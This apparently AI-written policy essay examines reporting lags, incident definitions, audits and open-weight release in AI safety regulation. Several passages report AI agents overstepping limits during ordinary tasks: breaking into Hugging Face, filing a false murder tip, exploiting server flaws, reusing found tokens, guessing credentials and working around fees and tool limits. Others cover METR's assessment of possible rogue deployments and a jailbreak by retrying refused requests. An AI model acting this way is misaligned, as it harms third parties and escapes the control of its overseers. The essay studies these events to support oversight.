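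The rule for internal models also covers only misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, and automated research, which could speed up AI development. A sudden gain in hacking ability might count, since it would make a misaligned model more dangerous, but a gain in biological knowledge alone would not start the 30-day period. The rule also handles late discovery poorly. If someone finds a new capability in a model that Anthropic has already released, a plain reading of the policy allows the company to wait for the next Risk Report.

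One strength of the rule is that it compares a new internal model with those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, rather than with the model just before it. After three successive improvements of 10%, a model is 33% better than the last one publicly analysed, so the company cannot avoid an analysis just by improving in small steps.

Reporting deadlines do not help if the company does not look in the right place. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the February report missed an existing gap in Anthropic's safeguards because the people who wrote it had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate the company's models. The August report disclosed the gap and raised the February risk rating from "very low" to "low". It also described how contractors had used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned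 work. Anthropic had received a tip about this in April, roughly four months before the report came out.

### METR's company-wide assessment

Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports. It must obtain an outside review only if a report both covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and contains substantial redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not ask for a review of the August report. Reviews also take time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to its review of one section of the February report. That review is dated May 8, more than two months after the February report.

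METR has also tried a more independent kind of periodic report. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) proposed to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry. The first attempt was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which confidential details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

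METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very robust.

The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, and METR published the report on May 19. The information was between 64 and 92 days old when readers received it, so the writing time was two to three months rather than the one month in the table. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, so its conclusion may have started to go out of date before outsiders could read it.

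The interval between assessments adds to the delay. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the second assessment ended on December 16 and METR again took 64 days to publish, the public would learn on February 18, 2027 about a capability that appeared on March 17, 2026. In those eleven months, task lengths would grow almost sevenfold if they doubled every four months. Reports published on that schedule could not give timely warning of a new capability, though this is hardly a criticism of a pilot.

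METR acknowledges other limits. Until a company approved the disclosure of its information, it could leave the pilot without public notice. Companies could have confidential details removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also writes that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor especially relevant. Unlike in some of METR's earlier evaluations, however, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR stands by its conclusions but says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

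Because companies can leave quietly, the public report could have looked the same if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after a bad result. There is no sign that this happened. However, the companies with the most alarming results have the strongest reason to withdraw, so a voluntary series of such reports could make the industry look safer than it is.

### Advantages of a fixed schedule

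A slow report can still be useful because it can cover models that are never released. Anthropic does not intend to release Model 2, so a rule that applies at release would not have produced any information about it. Outsiders learned what it could do from a report that was due anyway. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it regularly trains and tests exploratory models that it does not plan to release.

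Periodic reports can also cover the whole company. The danger from an internal model depends partly on what staff let it do, who monitors it and how well the company protects the weights, all of which can change without a new model. METR considers regular company-wide assessments much more promising for judging misalignment than the usual assessment of one model when it comes out. It adds that its broad access let it set an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

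A fixed date is also easy to enforce. If a report is due in August and does not appear, everyone can see that it is late. When a company sends no incident report, by contrast, outsiders cannot tell whether nothing happened or the company missed or withheld something. A fixed schedule leaves the company less room to decide whether it has to report, though it still decides much of what the report contains.

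Regular reports also allow comparisons over time. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between February and August, and Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also reported signs that its models were speeding up research. But two reports give only one rate of change, and a reader needs at least three to see whether that rate is increasing. With reports every six months, this takes a year plus the writing time.

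Mowshowitz, who is often critical of AI companies, was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of unflattering information it could have withheld. He also thinks a one-month gap between a report's coverage date and its publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Both judgements seem right. The reports are useful for deciding what rules the industry needs, but they are too out of date to guide a decision about a particular model this week.

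### Triggers and standing auditors

One way to shorten the lag is to add reports that depend on events, as Anthropic has done. If a company takes *J* months to recognise that something has changed and then has *N* months to publish, the lag is *J* + *N*. This is shorter than the average periodic lag when

*J* + *N* < *T*/2 + *W*.

A company might report every six months, take a month to write each report, and also have to report any new capability within a month of recognising it. The extra rule then saves time on average if the company recognises the capability within three months. That should not be difficult when a new model scores far above the last one on a standard test. It is much less certain when the capability emerges only with a better elicitation method.

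A rule can depend less on judgement if its trigger is measurable. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold, and also after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an illustrative rate from Anthropic's current policy, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit will usually come first. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the assessment is due after 3.8 months. Unlike a fixed calendar interval, this one shortens automatically when progress accelerates. But the trigger determined when the company had to test its models, not when it had to publish, and the 2026 policy relies instead on the calendar and the company's own determinations.

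SB 53 has only an incomplete trigger. Its provision on internal use mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but does not explain when an update is appropriate. California could make this more precise by requiring a summary within, say, 30 days of the first internal use of any model that outperforms the previous one on agreed tests. The office would then receive the information within about a month, instead of up to six months later as in the example above.

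Another way to reduce the lag is to put auditors inside the company permanently, so they need not wait for a report. Such access is possible in practice. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. An Anthropic employee initiated this exercise, which was separate from METR's pilot. If tests find the capability, an auditor who sees the results within a week and must notify an authority within three days would reduce the lag to at most ten days.

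The largest companies have promised to hire auditors, but the promise is much looser than this. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies would first review risks themselves, outside auditors and evaluators would then examine them, and the boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

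The September text contained no dates. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which the White House published and The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

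The auditors must start by the December deadline, but they have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. If an auditor examines a company once a year and takes a month to write up the results, a new capability could go unreported for up to 13 months, as with any other yearly report. The audits' usefulness also depends on the auditors' independence. The companies choose and presumably pay the auditors, and METR's experience suggests that even an evaluator who wants to be candid will think about being invited back.

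As Zuckerberg described them, the auditors' reports go to the company's board. This could make the arrangement faster than it looks, because a board, unlike a state office that receives summaries, can stop a model. If an auditor with standing access told the board of a dangerous capability within ten days, the board could act long before any public report was due. But officials and the public might not hear of it at all, and the company that built the model would decide whether it stayed in use.

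## Incident reports and what has to happen before one is due

The deadline for an incident report runs from the day a company discovers the incident, such as an injury caused by its model, rather than from a fixed date. The duty to report begins only when an event fits the legal definition, and a model can have a dangerous capability for months without causing such an event. Incident reporting is therefore less suited to sudden capabilities than it seems from the deadline alone.

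### What counts as an incident

SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". An event qualifies if it fits any of these descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
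- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

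Deception is the only one of the four that a company may have to report before anyone comes to harm, and only if it meets several conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that many worrying events would meet them all. Deception is hard to establish if it depends on what an AI agent intended, because a model that gets around a restriction may just be using every available means to finish its task. Officials may also be unable to judge whether an event shows an increased risk until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide.

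Suppose a company's lawyers think each of four conditions is 70% likely to hold: the model used deception, it did so to get around controls, no evaluation was designed to elicit this, and the event shows increased catastrophic risk. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 24%. So the lawyers could think each condition probably holds and still conclude that the company probably has nothing to report.

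The appearance of a dangerous capability does not by itself fit any of the four descriptions. Suppose a company's testers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The weights are secure, nobody is hurt, and the model answered the testers openly. Officials would want to know, but the company has no incident to report. The finding might reach the state later in a summary of risks from internal use, or in the transparency report if the company deploys the model.

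| Event | Does SB 53 require an incident report? |
|---|---|
| Testers find that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon | No |
| A thief copies that model's weights | Not until the theft results in death or injury |
| A model attacks a payment network and destroys $300 million of property, with no injuries | Probably not, because the damage is below $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, which injures one person | Yes |
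| A model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary work | Only if it does so to get around controls or monitoring, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Requiring harm before a report is due seems hardest to defend when a model is stolen, because the company cannot take the weights back and officials would want to know immediately. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when nobody has been harmed.

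State officials also apply the definition narrowly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the state concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

One of SB 53's opening findings describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. The definition of an incident suits that purpose much better than the findings' other aim of helping the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge. If a report is due only after harm occurs, it cannot prevent that first harm, however short the deadline.

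### Deadlines

A California company must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the company discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a capability that poses an imminent danger but has not yet caused such an incident does not trigger it.

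Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. New York's amended RAISE Act shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm. Companies sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
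|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company learns of it, or of facts that make it reasonable to believe it happened |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company learns its model was involved |
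| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU code covers more events than the American laws, since a theft of model weights counts even if no one is injured. But it too requires an incident report only after something has gone wrong, so a worrying test result would not be enough.

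California's SB 53 does not define "discovering", and New York's reference to a reasonable belief closes that gap. If an engineer notices strange activity in a log on June 1 and lawyers decide on June 20 that it was a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline could fall on June 16 or July 5, depending on which date counts as the discovery. In New York, the company could not easily wait for its lawyers' decision if the engineer's evidence was already strong.

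A report filed on time may still contain very little. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A company that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave open, including how hard it was for the model to escape the test environment, what safeguards it had, and how long the company took to notice. They recommend giving officials the power to investigate and to set more detailed requirements.

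### Three delays and one deadline

After an incident, the company has to discover it, then report it, and then someone has to act on the report. Let *E* be the number of days from the appearance of a capability to the first event that qualifies, *J* the days from that event to its discovery, and *N* the days from discovery to the report. An official who relies on incident reports then learns of the capability after

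*L* = *E* + *J* + *N* days,

and needs a further *R* days to restrain the model. SB 53 limits only *N*.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police during an automated test. Anthropic had the model make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

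The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, or ten if it told them on October 8, as it says. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip was not a critical safety incident under SB 53. It injured nobody, and the model misled the police, not its developer. Haiku 4.5 may not be a frontier model under the law, which encourages but does not require reports about models below its computing threshold. If SB 53 had applied, Anthropic would have had until October 13 to report and would have met the deadline with six days to spare. New York's 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward to October 1, reducing the total delay from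 81 days to 75. Even an instant report on discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days.

Monitoring would have saved far more time, since a company that checked its test logs every week would have found the tip by late July. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it sets no time limit for discovering them. Because the reporting deadline starts at discovery, the law also gives companies a weak incentive not to search thoroughly for incidents.

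Once notified, the police found the tip in their records. A filter had marked it as spam, so it had never reached investigators. The damage was small because a safeguard was in place before the tip arrived.

The time from report to action can be much longer when officials have to decide what to do. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review companies' incident reports but sets no deadline. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, which Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on October 2. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state sued on November 16, which was 118 days after the disclosure. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task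 models can complete doubles in less time than that. Lawsuits are slow, and OpenAI could change its own systems long before a court ruled. But if officials have no faster way to act, a shorter reporting deadline would help them little.

### What incident reports do well

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities would not have predicted the Philadelphia tip, because filling in a form takes no unusual skill. The fault was in the instructions and the live internet connection, and it showed only when a model did something its developers had not ruled out.

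Anthropic made the tip public on October 9 in a longer report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It grouped the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved federal, state and local agency websites. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and that it had notified each agency.

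Some of these cases do reveal something about capability. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. The model found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to copy the script's source code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to contact the server behind the map. Anthropic already knew that these models were good at hacking, but it learned that they might use the skill to get past obstacles in ordinary work. A test of the skill alone would probably not have shown this.

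A series of reports also lets people look for patterns. Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If several companies report the same behaviour, it is more likely to come from how developers train such agents than from one team's mistake.

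Other companies can then correct the fault before it affects them. After finding its cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also built software that blocked all the described cases when tested on them. Any developer that lets models browse during tests can take the same precautions.

But these disclosures were voluntary, and not all companies volunteer them. During a security test in May, Google's Gemini guessed credentials and got into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny reports that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, and that the episode became public in September. Google says the model stopped each time. A low number of known incidents at a company is therefore weak evidence that its models behave well.

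### Reporting near misses

The main proposed fix is to require companies to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. Companies would report unexpected events, safety and security failures, and signs of advanced capabilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but an event would no longer have to involve either one to be reportable.

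Including signs of advanced capabilities among reportable incidents would make the most difference for sudden capabilities. The company whose testers found on March 3 that a model could help make a pathogen would have to report the finding, by March 18 if California kept its 15-day deadline. The incident report would then be a notice about the capability itself, and *E* would be zero. The company would still have to run the right test, and officials would still need some way to act.

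Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI also asked for a stronger law after the Hugging Face break-in, though it had opposed SB 53.

One objection to a loose definition is that developers run so many agents that trivial reports could overwhelm a small state office. Suppose the office receives 20,000 reports a year, of which 20 point to a serious new danger. It screens them with a method that catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly passes on 5% of the others. Staff would then have about 1,000 reports to read, or four per working day, including 18 of the 20 serious ones. A few trained people could manage this. The two missed reports are a bigger worry, because a screen based on past incidents is likely to be worst at recognising new kinds of danger.

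Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency adjust the categories by regulation, so that companies can stop reporting events that everyone now understands. They would allow more relaxed deadlines for most events, and would let companies send a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would distract staff from containing the problem. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces in applying SB 53, and they expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential.

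Confidentiality is a harder problem. A detailed report may describe an unrepaired software flaw or a way around a company's safeguards, which would help an attacker if it leaked. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations for this reason and at their request. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Yet other companies need some of those details to correct the same fault. The public records law does not cover incident reports either, and the office's yearly report on them contains only anonymised, aggregated information. If the office reviews an incident just after one yearly report, the next may be a year away. Even then, a total such as "seven incidents involving internal use" would not help an engineer fix the fault. A faster channel for companies to share technical warnings, with the names removed, would be more useful.

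Companies may also fear incriminating themselves. California sued OpenAI over an incident whose cause OpenAI had itself disclosed, which could discourage other companies from disclosing theirs. But silence might not have prevented the lawsuit, because Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. The temptation to say nothing is much stronger after a near miss that no outsider has noticed.

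American aviation has a confidential reporting programme run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. AI companies could receive similar protection for promptly reporting unintended events, but not for concealment or recklessness. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have written a given report. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of the model may be enough to identify its maker.

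Even if protected from penalties, a company would still have some reason to avoid bad news, and it could avoid reporting by testing less. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a company's risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company gains by skipping them or doing them badly. A near-miss rule would therefore also need minimum requirements for testing and monitoring, even though these would make it more expensive than the light reporting duty it would replace.

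### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

Learning from incidents means accepting the harm that occurs before someone finds and corrects the cause. If each event does harm *h* and engineers need *k* events to understand the fault, the total harm is *k* × *h*. Suppose a fault in an AI agent costs users $10,000 each time and engineers need 20 cases to trace it. Users lose $200,000, but tracing the fault may prevent thousands of later cases. A cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage is far too much harm to accept, even if engineers understand the fault perfectly after the first one.

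It is also easier to tell whether a safeguard worked when incidents are frequent. If a company has about 100 incidents a year and the number falls to 50 after it adds a safeguard, the drop is far larger than chance would normally produce. But if a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a safeguard halves that, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe rises only from about 90% to about 95%. Ten years without one would be little evidence that the safeguard had worked, and by then developers would have replaced the models many times.

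Near misses partly make up for this when small and large accidents share a cause. When a model works around a fee or disables a security control to finish a task, it may in both cases be showing what Anthropic calls persistence. Developers who reduce this behavior in the harmless case probably make the dangerous case less likely too, and they can measure their progress.

Some disasters are not preceded by smaller incidents. Someone who uses a model to make a contagious pathogen does not first cause a series of minor outbreaks. People disagree about how often AI disasters would come with such warnings, but if one comes without warning, the first reportable incident may be the disaster itself. The earlier evidence would be a test result showing that the model could help someone make a pathogen, but SB 53 does not treat such a result as an incident.

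## Review after release and what can still be undone

A review after release can begin before a model injures anyone. The company monitors how people use the model, outsiders test it, and the company corrects or withdraws it if either finds a problem. The review usually starts too late to prevent the first misuse, because people outside the company can use the model from the day it comes out. It can still limit later damage if someone is able to change or withdraw the model.

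Suppose attackers use a new model to break into five companies a day from its release, and reviewers find the cause after 20 days. If the model is a hosted service, the developer blocks such requests a day later, after about 105 break-ins. If its weights are public, the developer cannot block them, and the break-ins continue until the victims repair their own software. If the repairs are finished 200 days after release, there are 1,000 break-ins, even though the review was just as quick.

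### Hosted, published and stolen models

A company can restrict or withdraw a hosted model within hours, because every request goes through the company's computers. METR says that taking a model offline ends the risk from malicious outside users. But those users keep whatever the model has already given them, so attack code the model wrote on Monday still works if the company withdraws the model on Tuesday. The company may also hesitate for longer than a few hours, since paying customers depend on the service.

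The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a company publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much, because anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

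Even after release, the largest open-weight models are hard to run. They have nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rent computers, and the rental firm could turn away a customer it knows to be an attacker. This would not stop a government or a criminal group with its own hardware.

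The permanence of published weights also has advantages. AISI notes that users can run such a model privately and adapt it, and no provider can change or discontinue it. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Outsiders can therefore examine a published model more thoroughly than a hosted one, but the developer cannot use their findings to change copies already in use.

Stolen weights are worse in both respects, because the company cannot recall them and outsiders cannot examine what the thief has. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft, and then nobody starts a review or warns potential victims. Cancelling the release does not remove the risk because, as METR observes, a trained model remains a target for theft for as long as the company keeps its weights. A Carnegie Endowment introduction to if-then commitments points out that a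 thief can also undo refusal training, just as someone who downloaded the model legally can.

### Twelve days for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some companies offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, which gives reviewers a short period when the release can still be reversed. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model on October 23, 2026, and announced that the weights would follow by November 4 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The weights became public on November 4, so reviewers had 12 days. Moonshot set both dates and therefore the length of the review period. If testing had taken seven days and writing up the results three, two days would have been left to decide whether to publish the weights.

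The testing of the previous model, Kimi K3, shows that a short review is feasible but may have no effect. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested K3's hacking abilities. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The testers also found that K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks. Callahan reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* that they published these preliminary findings on July 23, shortly before the weights were due. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights anyway, and neither institute had the power to stop it.

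According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company took a precaution of its own while training K3.1 Pro. It noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data of an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

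Moonshot measured how the removal affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of these tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for K3. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the increase since K3.

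An attacker who keeps retrying might lose even less. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would solve 89% of them with four attempts and 94% with five, so one or two extra attempts would roughly make up for the missing training data. But some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries, which would make removing the data more effective than this calculation suggests.

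Even so, a safeguard built into the weights has a clear advantage over a filter, because it comes with every copy and nobody can simply switch it off. Someone with enough hardware could retrain the model on security material, but this takes more effort than getting around a refusal. The safeguard is limited because writing an attack draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and Moonshot could not remove all of that knowledge and still sell a good programming model.

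Moonshot had to remove the data before and during training. If a reviewer had found an unacceptable skill on the fifth day after launch, the company could hardly have repeated those stages in the remaining week. It could only have postponed publication. That remedy is simple, but it requires a company willing to break a public promise or an authority able to make it do so.

Moonshot does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker already had a better alternative. The company also argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the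 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives some evidence for this, reporting that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

However, comparison with other models is a weak basis for a safety rule. If every open-weight developer stays three months behind the closed frontier, every capability of the leading closed models becomes available without enforceable safeguards three months later, no matter how dangerous it is. A rule based on harm would have to set a level of dangerous capability at which no developer may publish a model's weights, whatever its competitors have done.

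### What use reveals, and what happens first

One reason to review models after release is that rare faults are more likely to occur in widespread use than in testing. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions. A company that runs 2,000 tests before release has a 2% chance of seeing it. If the released model handles a million sessions a day, the fault occurs about ten times on the first day, though the company still has to notice it. Publishing the model's weights removes most of this advantage, because people run their copies on private systems that the developer cannot monitor.

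Reviewers can also keep testing a model after release, because the tools and further training that users add may bring out capabilities that earlier tests missed. Even with open weights, these late findings can be useful because people other than the developer can act on them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A published fix for a browser flaw reveals where the flaw is, and some users do not receive the update until later. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to build functioning attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Nobody can remove this ability from the downloaded copies, but browser makers can respond by delivering updates faster.

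The main objection to relying on review after release is that harm can come first, through theft, misuse by staff or the model's own actions. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the product. A review after release comes too late to address any of these risks, and if the weights have been published, it also comes too late to prevent ordinary misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. The finding was useful, but it came too late to be a reason to delay the release.

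The White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones so far, according to The Next Web. If that is right, the reviews leave out the models that nobody can withdraw after release, although companies can still withdraw the closed ones.

### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody can recall published weights, so other people have to prepare for them. They have time to do so because the most capable models have so far usually been closed. When a closed model gains a new hacking skill, defenders with access to it can look for flaws and fix them before an open-weight model gains the same skill. The time available depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which researchers have measured in several ways.

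In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the day each model's weights became public and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Epoch AI made a similar comparison using its own index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI looked only at hacking, as did the Epoch AI researchers whose results Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

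| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General capability | Amazon's Ergo | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Average of the leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
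| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured on December 3. The number rose from 64 because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. Anyone preparing against K3.1 Pro had 64 days, because attackers could download it from then on. All these lags start when a closed model becomes public. Its developer may have had the capability for months before that, but outsiders who did not know about it could not prepare.

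It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its later results suggest that open-weight models were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, though it comes from different tests. Mozilla found that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's latest doubling time for frontier models is 3.6 months, so closed models may no longer be improving more slowly than open ones.

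AISI warned that the lag it had found did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown in April. By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, although some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then.

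A few months is a short time for an organisation that updates its software slowly. If a hospital needs 90 days to test and install an update, a six-month lag leaves about three months for someone to find the flaw and write the fix. With a 64-day lag, the hospital would be exposed for almost four weeks even if the fix had been ready on the first day. Slow reporting also uses up this time. Anthropic's policy can allow about seven months before the company has to publicly report a capability it discovers in a released model, and by then an open-weight model might have the same capability.

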